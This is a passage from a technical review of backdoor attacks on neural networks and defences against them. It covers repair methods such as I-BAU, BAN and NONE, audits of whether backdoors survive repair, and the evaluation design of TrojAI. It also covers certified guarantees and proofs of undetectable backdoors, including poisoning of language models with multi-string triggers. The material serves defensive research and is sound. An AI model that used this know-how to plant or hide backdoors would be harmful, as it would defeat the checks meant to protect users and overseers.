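The obvious way to solve this is to alternate, finding a shared perturbation with an existing algorithm and then training against it. When Zeng and colleagues tried this 20 times, the ASR fell slowly and erratically and differed a lot between runs. One reason they give is that the existing algorithm adds up perturbations made for single images, which can cancel out. Another is that each training step treats the perturbation as fixed, although the worst perturbation changes when the model does. If $H$ is the average loss, the full gradient has two terms:

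$$\frac{d}{d\theta}H(\delta(\theta),\theta) = \nabla_\theta H + \big(\nabla_\theta\,\delta\big)^{\top}\nabla_\delta H$$

The second term is zero if the inner search has reached a peak of the loss, but a search of a few steps usually hasn't. The I-BAU algorithm estimates this term and includes it in each update. Its formula for $\nabla_\theta\,\delta$ is exact only at a peak, where the term isn't needed, and approximate elsewhere. I-BAU's runs were faster and smoother than the simple method's, but I-BAU also searches for the perturbation differently, so this comparison can't show how much the extra term contributes.

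Zeng and colleagues compared I-BAU with Neural Cleanse's unlearning and with Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), which fine-tunes the model to match a second network's internal attention maps. They poisoned 20% of the training data for a small VGG network, then used 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images to repair it. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for five of the eight attacks. The smooth trigger is a faint pattern without sharp edges, and in the last row each class has its own target. Zeng and colleagues treat an ASR of about 10% as random guessing.

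| Trigger | Before repair | Neural Cleanse | NAD | I-BAU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets patch | 98% | 9% | 12% | 12% |
| Blended overlay | 100% | 34% | 13% | 13% |
| Smooth pattern | 99% | 47% | 54% | 18% |
| Watermark | 100% | 6% | 1% | 3% |
| Patch, one target per class | 85% | 83% | 2% | 10% |

Unlearning with Neural Cleanse worked on five of the seven triggers with a single target. It did worst on the overlay and the smooth pattern, which cover the whole image. This is expected if the recovered pattern is only part of the trigger. Unlearning had almost no effect when each class had its own target, because no label stood out. NAD lowered the ASR in most cases but greatly reduced accuracy, which fell from 85% to 57% for the watermark. I-BAU kept accuracy between 80% and 84%.

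I-BAU also needed fewer clean images. With 100, it lowered the watermark's ASR to 4%, though accuracy fell from 85% to 77%. Neural Cleanse's unlearning left the ASR at 99.9% with the same number. On CIFAR-10, I-BAU took an average of 7 seconds to bring an attack's ASR below 20%, compared with 385 seconds for Neural Cleanse.

These figures depend on when the defender stops the repair. On CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues report I-BAU's ASR at the point where its accuracy had fallen to about that of the most effective competing defence. A real defender can't choose this stopping point, because identifying the most effective competitor requires the attacker's trigger.

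Other results have been less favourable. *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (2023), which proposes another method of this kind, tested I-BAU on a harder task, where undefended models were only about 45% accurate. I-BAU left the patch's ASR at 99.9%. Neural Cleanse's unlearning brought the ASR below 1% for all six attacks, but accuracy fell to 20% on average and to 5% for the patch. The paper's own method lowered the patch's ASR to zero with an accuracy of 40%. However, the model gave the true label to only 6% of images with the patch, so the patch still disrupted the model even though it no longer produced the target label.

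### Where do the adversarial examples of a trojaned model land?

I-BAU never searches for the target label. It assumes that the single perturbation that most disrupts classification across many images resembles the trigger, or at least exploits the same weakness. The drop in ASR is indirect evidence for this assumption.

Abad and colleagues ran untargeted projected gradient descent, limited to 8/255 per pixel, on ResNet-18 networks with four kinds of backdoor, and counted the labels that the perturbed CIFAR-10 images received. Most images got a wrong label, but the target label was among the least common. In the WaNet model it accounted for 1% of the results, compared with the 11% that an even spread over the nine wrong labels would give. They explain that such a search crosses the nearest boundary, which for most images doesn't lead to the target label. This is consistent with Edraki and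 colleagues' CIFAR-10 models, in which many-to-one backdoors changed the average boundary distance very little.

The result is a problem for any repair method that treats ordinary adversarial examples as substitutes for triggered inputs. It is much weaker evidence against I-BAU, which looks for one perturbation shared by all images. Abad and colleagues perturbed each image separately, so each could cross whichever boundary was closest to it. A shared perturbation can't be tailored to each image in this way, so it is more likely to exploit the backdoor, which the attacker built to work on all images.

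The searches also limit the perturbation differently. Abad and colleagues allow each value of a CIFAR-10 image to change by at most 8/255, which gives a maximum L2 length of 1.7, compared with I-BAU's limit of 10. A white patch changes dark pixels by far more than 8/255, so Abad and colleagues' search could not have found it. Settling the matter would require running both searches on the same trojaned models, with the same length limit, and counting how often each ends at the target label. A clean model would provide the baseline, since a shared perturbation often favours one label there too.

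### BAN: perturbing neurons instead of inputs

In *BAN*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) look for damaging changes to the network itself. They multiply each neuron's weights by $1+\delta$ and its bias by $1+\xi$, and use gradient steps to find the values of $\delta$ and $\xi$ that most increase the loss on clean images. On CIFAR-10, they limit the change to each weight or bias to 30% of its original value.

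The linear example shows why this could expose a backdoor. Suppose a clean input has $x_1 = -2$ and a little background content that resembles the trigger, so $x_2 = 0.3$. With $a = 5$, the score is $-2 + 1.5 = -0.5$, and the input keeps its correct label. If noise lowers the weight on $x_1$ by 30% and raises $a$ by 30%, the score becomes $-1.4 + 1.95 = 0.55$, and the input gets the target label without a trigger. In the clean model, where $a = 0.1$, the same noise changes the score from $-1.97$ to $-1.36$, so the label stays correct.

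Xu and colleagues saw this pattern in real networks. As they increased the noise, a trojaned ResNet-18 assigned the target label to more and more images from every class, whereas a clean one made fewer errors and didn't favour that label. The effect varied between searches, so BAN adds a second step. It finds a small set of internal features that is enough to predict the correct label, then runs the noisy network on the remaining features. If the predictions for clean images concentrate on one label, BAN reports a backdoor. In a test on a simple four-layer network, the trojaned model assigned the target label to 3,607 of 5,000 clean images, compared with 419 for the clean model. This is direct evidence that damaging perturbations lead to the target label, but the perturbations were applied to neurons, not inputs.

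As a scanner, BAN correctly classified 97% of 360 CIFAR-10 models and flagged none of the 60 clean ones. But its second step is sensitive to the penalty on the number of features. At a penalty of 0.7, the search kept nearly all the features (a total mask size of 7,898 out of 8,192), and at 0.8 it kept very few (597). Xu and colleagues chose 0.75 by looking at the mask size, and another network could need a different value.

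To repair a model, they fine-tune it on clean images while requiring correct labels both with and without the noise:

$$\min_{w,b}\ \ell\big(f(x; w, b),\, y\big) + \lambda\,\ell\big(f(x; (1+\delta)w, (1+\xi)b),\, y\big)$$

$w$ and $b$ are the weights and biases, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The fine-tuning uses 5% of the training data. The second term is a loss on clean images that depends on the backdoor. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such loss in the linear example. The table shows the ASR on CIFAR-10. Bpp is an attack whose trigger slightly reduces the number of colours in an image.

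| Trigger | Before repair | Ordinary fine-tuning | BAN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets patch | 99% | 88% | 2% |
| Blended noise | 100% | 100% | 4% |
| WaNet | 99% | 1% | 1% |
| Input-aware | 98% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Bpp | 100% | 4% | 3% |

Average accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 92.4%. The neuron noise clearly helped with the patch and the overlay, but ordinary fine-tuning was enough for the other three attacks. Perhaps those triggers alter features that clean images also use, so training on clean images also changes the weights for those features. Xu and colleagues report repair results for only these three attacks on the larger datasets, Tiny ImageNet and a 200-class subset of ImageNet, so the low attack success rates there, all below 3%, don't show that the noise was needed. BAN's weakest repair result was on a Swin transformer, a different type of network, where the overlay still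 worked on 26% of images.

### Stopping the backdoor from forming

Someone who controls the training can act before the backdoor is complete. In *Training with More Confidence*, Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2022) start from the shape of the region that a patch creates. If an input consists of three numbers, $(x, y, z)$, and the trigger sets $z$ to 5, every triggered input lies on the plane $z = 5$. For the trigger to always work, the model must assign the target label to the whole plane. They prove this for the general case and conclude that a complete and exact backdoor always corresponds to one flat region.

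The theorem nearly restates what a perfect patch does, and it assumes that no other pattern works. Real triggers keep working after large changes, so the region is more like a thick slab than a plane. The theorem also doesn't fit overlays, because each pixel keeps part of the original image, so the triggered images don't lie on a common plane.

The defence rests on a further step, which Wang and colleagues support with observations rather than a proof. Most image networks use ReLU, a function that passes positive values on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron whose input is almost always positive therefore behaves like a linear function. Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 so that they knew which neurons carried the backdoor, and found that the inputs to those neurons were mostly positive when the trigger was present but not otherwise. They argue that such neurons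 produce the flat region. Their training method, NONE, repeats these steps:

1. Train the network and record each neuron's values on all training images.
2. Mark the neurons whose inputs are almost always positive.
3. Split each marked neuron's values into a normal group and the rest, and remove the images whose values lie far from the normal group.
4. Reset the marked neurons to fresh starting values and continue training.

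Across several datasets, networks and types of poisoning, NONE lowered the average ASR from 93.3% to 1.9%, while NAD lowered it to 34.1%. On CIFAR-10 with three networks, NONE found at least 98% of the poisoned images, and at least 98% of the images it removed were poisoned. Even when only 0.5% of the data was poisoned, it left an ASR of 2.5%. It failed against large patches. The ASR after training was 5% for a patch of 9 by 9 pixels, 32% for 15 by 15 and 99.8% for 20 by 20, which covers over a third of the image.

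NONE reduced accuracy on clean data by about two percentage points on average, and by up to five on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Wang and colleagues also used clean data to test natural trojans. With patches covering 2% to 12% of the image, the average success rate on four ordinary networks was between 54% and 88%, and NONE reduced it to between 34% and 57%. NONE almost eliminates planted backdoors but leaves much of the natural weakness in place, which matters for any test that searches a repaired model for patterns that still work.

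### Do other patterns still work after a repair?

Abad and colleagues argue that a repair can disable the trained trigger without removing the backdoor. A ResNet-18 condenses the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image into 512 internal features, so many different changes to the image can produce the same change in the features. If the model gives the target label whenever the features move in a certain direction, an alternative trigger that moves them in that direction would also produce the target label.

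To find this direction, they took correctly classified images, computed their average features with and without the trigger, and subtracted one average from the other. They scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction $d$. For each of 100 clean images they then moved the features directly, without changing the image:

$$\varphi_\alpha = \varphi(x) + \alpha\, s\, d$$

Here $\varphi(x)$ stands for the image's features and $s$ for the distance the real trigger moves them. On a model with a BadNets patch, the average probability of the target label rose from about 7% at $\alpha = 0$ to about 90% at $\alpha = 0.6$, and to nearly 100% at $\alpha = 1$. The images differed most when $\alpha$ was between 0.3 and 0.7.

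In effect, this measures an activation threshold inside the network, and most images reached it well before the full shift. It also shows that one average direction works for individual images. The smooth rise is less informative. Only one linear layer follows these features, so moving them steadily in a direction that favours one label must eventually produce that label in any model. Moving a clean model's features towards the average features of its "frog" images should give a similar curve for "frog".

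Abad and colleagues then audited repaired models. For each clean image, they searched for a small change that produces the target label and moves the features along $d$. The table shows how often the original trigger and the perturbations from this search worked on CIFAR-10.

| Trigger | Trigger after BAN | Search after BAN | Trigger after NAD | Search after NAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets patch | 12% | 81% | 9% | 63% |
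| WaNet | 9% | 82% | 10% | 68% |
| Blended overlay | 9% | 87% | 8% | 79% |
| Input-aware | 21% | 74% | 10% | 85% |

Before the repairs, the search had succeeded on 92% to 100% of images, so both methods made the search somewhat harder. Abad and colleagues also gave the defender the true trigger and fine-tuned the models on triggered images with correct labels. The ASR of the original trigger fell close to chance, except for input-aware triggers, but the searched perturbations often still worked. Even when the researchers made the models unlearn the searched perturbations instead, these still succeeded on more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images for the patch, the overlay and WaNet.

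They conclude that the backdoor survives these repairs and that a defence has to remove the whole region in feature space. The linear example makes this plausible, since the boundary was still too close after the trigger had stopped working. Tao and colleagues' curly lines in WaNet models are independent evidence that alternative triggers exist. But the audit doesn't show that an alternative trigger survives a repair, because the perturbations found by the search could also be ordinary adversarial examples.

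### Separating a surviving backdoor from ordinary weakness

The searches could change each pixel by a large amount, probably up to 32/255. Abad and colleagues give this limit for their main experiments and 8/255 as the default in an appendix, without saying which applies to the models repaired with BAN and NAD. Before any repair, a plain targeted search with a limit of 8/255 reached the target label for only 22% of images in the input-aware model, so success rates of 74% and 85% after repair would be surprising at that limit.

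A change of 32/255 in every value of a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 length of about 7. Paiton and colleagues' ordinary network mislabelled nearly every image after a change of length 0.25. Reaching a particular label takes a longer change than reaching the nearest one, but 7 is 28 times 0.25. Even the limit of 8/255 allows a change about seven times as long as 0.25.

Other results in the paper also point to ordinary weakness. In the WaNet model, the trained trigger worked on only 60% of images, but the perturbations found by the search worked on all of them, so the search evidently doesn't depend on how well the attacker's trigger works. Each perturbation is also made for a single image, as an adversarial example is. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of perturbations needn't protect a model, backdoored or not, against others, which could explain the failure to unlearn them.

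Abad and colleagues' main answer is that the perturbations move the features along the backdoor direction $d$. However, the audit directly rewards this movement, so finding it isn't independent evidence. They report that a plain search without this reward reaches similar success rates and also moves the features partly along $d$. That could happen even without a surviving backdoor. The final layer's weights for the target label point partly along $d$, so any change that raises that label's score is likely to move the features that way.

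Running the same search on clean models would settle much of this, but Abad and colleagues report no such search in the main text or the appendices. They tested clean models only with the original triggers, which produced the target label about as often as chance. A proper control would train clean models on the same data, put them through BAN or NAD as well, since fine-tuning can itself make a network easier or harder to fool, and search for the same label with the same limit. If the search succeeds on 80% of images in both groups, it provides no evidence of a surviving backdoor. If it succeeds on 80% in the repaired trojaned models and 30% in the repaired clean ones, the backdoor probably accounts for most of the difference.

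Running the search towards each of the ten labels in the repaired model would show whether the target label is still unusually easy to reach. This check takes less compute because it needs no extra models. Some labels are easier to reach than others even without a backdoor, so a small difference would be weak evidence. A single perturbation that works on many images would be stronger evidence than one made for each image, and Abad and colleagues name this as future work.

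The success rate at a fixed limit is also a blunt measure, because both groups could score close to 100% at 32/255, which would hide a real difference. It would be more informative to measure the smallest change that gives each image the target label and compare the typical length of these changes with that in clean models. If the typical length were 0.5 before repair, 0.9 afterwards and 1.5 in clean models, the repair would have moved the boundary only 40% of the way back, even if the original trigger no longer worked.

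## How should such a defence be tested, and what can be guaranteed?

To judge whether a model has a backdoor by comparing it with clean models, a defender needs reference models that match the suspect's architecture, data and training. The defender also needs a cutoff based on the reference models' scores, and fresh models to test that cutoff on.

### From a distance to a decision

Suppose someone wants to check whether a CIFAR-10 classifier has a label that is unusually easy to reach. One procedure would be:

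1. Train 20 clean models. For each of the ten labels, record the average length of the smallest change that gives clean images that label.
2. Measure the same ten lengths in the suspect and divide each by the clean average. The suspect's score is the smallest of the ten ratios.
3. Train another 19 clean models and score them in the same way. Flag the suspect if its score is lower than all of theirs.

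If clean models need an average change of 1.5 to reach "frog" and the suspect needs 0.9, the ratio for that label is 0.6. If the lowest score among the 19 models is 0.78, the defender flags the suspect.

A clean suspect from the same training process as the 19 reference models has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring lowest of the twenty, so the false-alarm rate is 5%. This holds for any distribution of scores, whereas the cutoffs in MDTD and Neural Cleanse assume a normal distribution. Taking the smallest of ten ratios as the suspect's score doesn't raise the rate, because each reference model is scored the same way.

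However, the 5% is an average over the sets of 19 models the defender might have trained. For about one set in seven, the true false-alarm rate is above 10%. With 199 models and a cutoff at the tenth-lowest score, the rate would usually be between 2% and 8%. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, the defender needs at least 99 models.

Testing the cutoff requires additional models. If 59 fresh clean models raise no alarm, one can be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 5%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% requires 299 clean models with no alarms. BAN flagged none of 60 clean CIFAR-10 models, which is compatible with a rate of nearly 5%. The test also needs trojaned models with several kinds of trigger and label mapping, since Edraki and colleagues found that some backdoors shorten the average boundary distance and others lengthen it.

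### How much do clean models vary?

Adversarial training can move the boundary much more than a backdoor does, so the reference models have to match the suspect model's training closely. Reese and colleagues explain that models fine-tuned from one public model keep weights close to it, which makes them much easier to compare than models trained from scratch, whose weights end up very different. A defender who knows which public model a suspect came from should therefore fine-tune the reference models from the same one.

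Even a perfect match leaves random variation. One experiment in TrojAI's work on model capacity uses small networks that sort dots on a plane into two classes to test whether a trojaned network uses more of its capacity. For each layer, the program records which neurons are positive for each dot. A layer of eight neurons has 256 possible patterns, or 128 per class, which is 7 bits. If the dots of one class produce only four patterns, equally often, the layer uses 2 bits and its inefficiency is 7 − 2 = 5. If a backdoor makes that class use eight equally frequent patterns, the inefficiency falls to 4.

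When the same network was retrained from new random weights, this measure varied with a standard deviation of up to about 0.46. Two trojans in a simple pattern of dots changed it by at least 0.45 for one class and 0.70 for the other, and a trojan in a harder, spiral pattern changed it much less. Some trojans therefore had about as much effect as retraining. More reference models would give a better estimate of the clean average, but the suspect network is still the result of one random training run and could lie 0.46 from that average without a backdoor.

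The same chapter compares one clean and three trojaned ResNet-101 traffic-sign classifiers, and finds levels of neuron use in the trojaned models that are missing from the clean one. The difference could be ordinary variation, because there is only one clean model and the traffic signs differ across all four.

### When backdoors are rare

Suppose a scanner detects 90% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, and 1% of the models it scans are trojaned. Among 10,000 models, the results would be:

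| | Flagged | Passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trojaned | 90 | 10 |
| Clean | 495 | 9,405 |

Of the 585 flagged models, 90 are trojaned, or about 15%. In a test set where half the models are trojaned, as in TrojAI, about 95% of the same scanner's alarms would be correct. A pass is more informative in practice, because only about 0.1% of the models that pass are trojaned, a tenth of the original share.

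Running a second scanner on the flagged models would help. If it had the same error rates and made independent mistakes, about 77% of the models that both scanners flagged would be trojaned. But the mistakes are probably not independent, since in some TrojAI rounds at least half of the best detectors misjudged the same clean models.

An AUC doesn't give the error rates at any one cutoff. If the scores of clean and trojaned models follow normal distributions with the same spread, a scanner with an AUC of 90% detects about 57% of trojaned models at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and about 30% at a rate of 1%. Detecting 90% of trojaned models at a false-alarm rate of 5%, as in the example, requires an AUC of about 98%.

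### TrojAI's hidden tests

TrojAI tested detectors on models that the detectors' developers had never seen. Its test team trained 19,264 models, about half of them trojaned, and divided the models in most rounds into training, test and holdout sets. In the image round of February 2021, the public training set had 1,007 models, and the hidden test and holdout sets had 288 each. Teams submitted their software as a sealed package, which NIST ran on its own machines without a network connection. Reese and colleagues chose this over releasing the test models because teams could have inspected released models by hand, and the programme wanted automatic detectors.

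Teams could submit about every 12 hours, so they could have tuned a detector to the test set by trial and error. The holdout set was meant to reveal such tuning. Later rounds offered fewer training models, to favour detectors that adapt to a new kind of model from little data. A language-model round in October 2024 had 11 training models and 136 test models.

The TrojAI programme first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes. If a detector gives a clean model a 90% probability of being trojaned, the penalty is 2.3. At 99.9% it is 6.9, although both answers lead to the same wrong decision. A detector that always answers 50% gets a penalty of only 0.69. Teams therefore spent a lot of time calibrating their detectors' probabilities and learned to avoid extreme ones. TrojAI later switched to the AUC, which depends only on how a detector ranks the models, so calibration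 no longer affected the score. But someone who has to accept or reject a single model still needs a cutoff, which the AUC doesn't test.

False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme. A network that consistently misclassifies one kind of image may have a backdoor or may just be badly trained. The test team tried to remove this ambiguity by using only accurate models and making them reasonably robust to adversarial examples. That made the test fairer but also easier than real use, where a buyer may have to judge a clean model that is inaccurate or fragile.

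For repairs, TrojAI combined two results in a score called fidelity:

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

For clean models, the first factor is set to 1. A repair that halves the attack success rate (ASR) without reducing accuracy scores 0.5, and so does one that eliminates the backdoor but halves the accuracy. Evaluators therefore need to look at both factors, and at clean models separately. In the June 2024 image round, simple weight pruning scored 0.52 and left clean models with 51% accuracy. PSMA, which corrects the network's internal activations, scored 0.97 and left them with 98%. Fidelity measures the response to the original trigger only, so a repaired model could score well and still respond to an alternative trigger.

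### Detectors that learn the test

Reese and colleagues checked whether detectors had memorised the training models or worked only on the kind of model in their own round, since either can make a detector appear better than it is.

Results on the training, test and holdout sets of the February 2021 round were compared to check for memorisation. One team's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the training models but poorly on both hidden sets. Its fifth did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, well enough to meet the round's target. Teams did not do clearly better on the test set than on the holdout set, so they don't seem to have exploited their repeated submissions.

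Detectors from each of three image rounds were tested on models from the other two to check whether they had specialised. The ARM-UCSD team's detectors did well on their own round, December 2020, but poorly on those of August 2020 and February 2021. Another team, Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, improved over time, and some of its February 2021 detectors did well on the August 2020 models and reasonably well on the December 2020 ones. All three rounds used image classifiers with planted triggers, so their models are much more alike than those someone might download.

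A hidden test therefore needs two sets of models. New models of the same kind as those used in training show whether the detector has memorised its training set, and models with other architectures, data and triggers show how far its cutoff can be trusted elsewhere.

### How published defences are usually tested

Most papers test much less than this. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that 73% used only MNIST or CIFAR-10. About 58% considered an attacker who knows the defence, about 5% reported running time, and most didn't discuss how the defence affects a clean model.

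They then ran about 2,800 experiments of their own, with five attacks, four network architectures and the default settings of each defence. These took more than 170 days of computing time. On ImageNet, only one defence worked well. Meta-Sift, which sifts the data before training, kept accuracy between roughly 66% and 80% and the ASR at or below 1%. But on CIFAR-100 it was one of the most harmful, as the results on data without any backdoor show:

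| Defence | Average accuracy on CIFAR-100, no attack |
| --- | --- |
| Spectral Signatures | 69% |
| NAD | 68% |
| I-BAU | 40% |
| Meta-Sift | 13% |
| AIBD | 4% |

I-BAU kept accuracy above 80% in Zeng and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10. Abad, Krček and colleagues concede that tests with default settings probably underestimate several defences. Such tests are still fair for a user who has no triggered inputs, because that user can't measure the ASR to tune the settings.

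Repeating an experiment can also change the result. In ten runs with a BadNets patch on CIFAR-100, accuracy was stable for most defences, but the ASR varied widely for more than half. A single run is therefore a poor basis for ranking two defences. For its own test of scanners, the survey describes ten poisoned models and no clean ones, which gives a detection rate but no false-alarm rate.

### Triggers that tolerate little

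Attackers can train backdoors that respond only to near-exact triggers. This weakens scanners that rely on tolerance, but it also makes the backdoors less reliable. Let the tolerance $\tau$ be the length of the smallest change that breaks the trigger. If the decision boundary is flat there, Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each pixel value breaks the trigger with probability $\Phi(-\tau/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.05$, failure is practically impossible at a tolerance of 0.5, but the failure rate is 2% at 0.1 and 16% at 0.05.

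This matters to an attacker who has to put a sticker in front of a camera. An attacker who can upload an exact digital file is unaffected, unless the defender alters every file on arrival, for example by compressing or blurring it. A Boston University team blurred images in TrojAI, reasoning that triggers tend to contain fine detail. Ordinary images do too, so blurring can reduce clean accuracy, as noise did in Qiu and colleagues' test of a narrow backdoor.

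A narrow backdoor makes the smallest perturbation that moves a clean image to the target label harder for a gradient search to find, but it doesn't make that perturbation larger, and the perturbation still can't be larger than the trigger.

Weight analysis avoids the search. Besides the sums of final-layer weights, the TrojAI teams used the singular values of each layer's weight matrix and the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights. Neither depends directly on how exact the trigger is, but like other forms of weight analysis, both are weak on large networks.

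In language models, a stricter trigger makes examples harder to find but not harder to learn from. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) fine-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to give a fixed reply only if a prompt contained all of $k$ chosen strings, with $k$ from 1 to 10. He then played the defender, training a second copy of each original model on labelled examples to recognise such prompts. This copy needed about as many examples as the attacker had, and at most about three times as many.

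When the defender had to find likely triggers with PICCOLO, a trigger-inversion method, and label them by the trojaned model's replies, the number of examples needed depended on $k$. It stayed the same for one or two strings and roughly tripled for three to eight. For ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. A few triggered prompts from a real incident could therefore be more useful than a long search.

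### What a certificate covers

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the model's answer. The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a guarantee up to that limit. If a model classifies 700 of 1,000 images correctly and the proof covers 450 of those up to a distance of 1, its certified accuracy at that distance is 45%.

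Adding noise to inputs, as Cohen and colleagues do, guarantees that the label stays the same near an input, but not that it is right. If a trojaned model gives the target label to 99% of the noisy copies of a triggered image, the certificate guarantees the attacker's label near that image. Rajabi and colleagues found larger average radii for triggered images than for clean ones in nearly every test, so a user who took a large radius as a sign of safety would tend to trust the triggered images most.

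Any guarantee about a backdoor has to cover the training data too. *RAB* (2020) does this by making many copies of the training set, adding different random noise to each, and training a separate classifier on each copy. The final answer is the label most classifiers predict. If the majority is large enough, a limited change to the training images can't alter that label.

The formula for the certified radius shows how limited that change is. One can treat the whole training set and the test image as one long list of numbers with noise on every number. If the attacker adds a trigger of length $\varepsilon$ to $m$ training images and to the test image, the total change has length $\varepsilon\sqrt{m+1}$, and this has to be smaller than the certified radius. With noise of standard deviation 0.5 and 1,000 classifiers that all agree, the radius is about 1.23 at 99.9% confidence. The longest trigger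 that the guarantee covers is then:

| Poisoned training images | Longest trigger covered (L2) |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.17 |
| 500 | 0.055 |

With 50 poisoned images, the guarantee covers triggers up to a length of about 0.17. A trigger of that length, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, would change each value by 0.003, which is less than one step on the 0 to 255 scale. A white three-by-three patch has a length of 5.2, about 30 times over the limit. Extending the guarantee to this patch would take noise with a standard deviation of about 15 on pixel values between 0 and 1, which would leave nothing to learn from.

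The guarantee in this calculation also covers only changes to pixels. If the attacker relabelled the poisoned images, the baseline for comparison is a model trained on the same images without the trigger but with the wrong labels. Fifty mislabelled images among 50,000 would probably do little harm, but to extend the guarantee to labels, the defence has to randomise them too. Images that the attacker adds to the dataset, rather than alters, need a different argument.

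*On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) similarly found through experiments that such guarantees are possible in theory, but that existing methods based on added noise have limited effectiveness.

The detection guarantee in *RPP* covers long triggers, while smoothing guarantees cover short ones. The two could in principle complement each other, but there may be a wide range of trigger lengths between them that neither covers.

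### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some backdoors provably cannot be detected by any practical test, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove two results of this kind in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, both for an attacker who supplies the trained model.

The first holds for any classifier and assumes that secure digital signatures exist. A user who can only send inputs can't feasibly find any input on which the trojaned model and the original differ. Seeing examples of triggered inputs doesn't help the user make new ones.

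The second result is stronger but narrower. Even a user with the weights and the training data can't tell the trojaned model from a clean one. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU neurons. The first proof assumes that certain problems about high-dimensional lattices are hard to solve, and the second assumes that a hidden sparse pattern in random data is hard to detect. The attacker needs to control the randomness used in training. Neither proof covers ordinary deep networks.

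These results limit what anyone can learn from measured boundary distances. Suppose a training method always produced perfectly robust classifiers. An undetectable backdoor for that method would give a second classifier in which every input has an adversarial example close by. No efficient algorithm, including DeepFool and projected gradient descent, could reliably tell the two classifiers apart. The distances these algorithms compute for the backdoored classifier would be valid upper limits, but the true distances would be much shorter.

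Goldwasser and colleagues consider remedies that don't require detection. The user could demand proof that the supplier ran the agreed training correctly, including its use of random numbers. This works if the supplier provides only computing power, but is much harder if the supplier also designs the training. The user could fine-tune the model, but the backdoors based on signatures survive this, and it is not known whether the second type can too. Adding noise to each input can neutralise a backdoor if the user knows how large the attacker's changes are. But an attacker who knows about the noise can plan for it, and at worst the noise needed would make the model useless on clean inputs.

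### When can a defender recognise the trigger?

In *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues use a game to study whether a defender can recognise the trigger when it arrives. The attacker changes a function so that it gives a different answer on one input, the trigger, and almost nowhere else. The defender receives the function and an input and has to say whether the input is the trigger. The trigger must be drawn at random from the ordinary inputs, so the attacker can't pick a convenient one.

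An efficient defence provably exists whenever the possible functions are efficiently learnable, that is, when a fast algorithm can find a close approximation from a reasonable number of examples. The defender can label random inputs with the suspect function, learn a new function from them and compare the two on the incoming input. The random inputs rarely contain the trigger, so the new function will probably give the original answer on an input that does, and the disagreement exposes the trigger.

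There is a proof that no efficient defence exists for the much larger class of all circuits of reasonable size. It assumes that indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that hides how a program works, is possible. A trained image classifier may still be defensible, because training may never produce the hardest circuits in this class. The positive result is also limited, because it assumes that the trigger is drawn at random from ordinary inputs, and a photograph of a road sign with an attacker's sticker on it is not.

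Kaneko argues that the cryptographic barrier disappears if the attacker can act only through the labels of poisoned data. The backdoor works only if the model learns the rule that separates triggered inputs from others. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule, so the attacker cannot plant a rule this way that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

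He tested this with two secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. The first depended on the number at one secret position. With 10,000 triggered training examples, the attackers' models applied it to new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models recognised it with 85% to 93%. The second combined all 16 numbers with secret weights, and the attackers' models memorised examples without learning it. They got 82% to 87% of their training examples right, but on new lists both they and the defenders' models scored about 50%, no better than guessing.

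The proof requires access to the model's weights and labelled examples from the same distribution as the attacker's. It doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights, control the randomness of training or design the poisoned inputs around a secret. Most defenders also start without triggered examples. For them, the proof rules out a cryptographic obstacle to learning the trigger from examples, but it doesn't guarantee that they will find any triggered examples.
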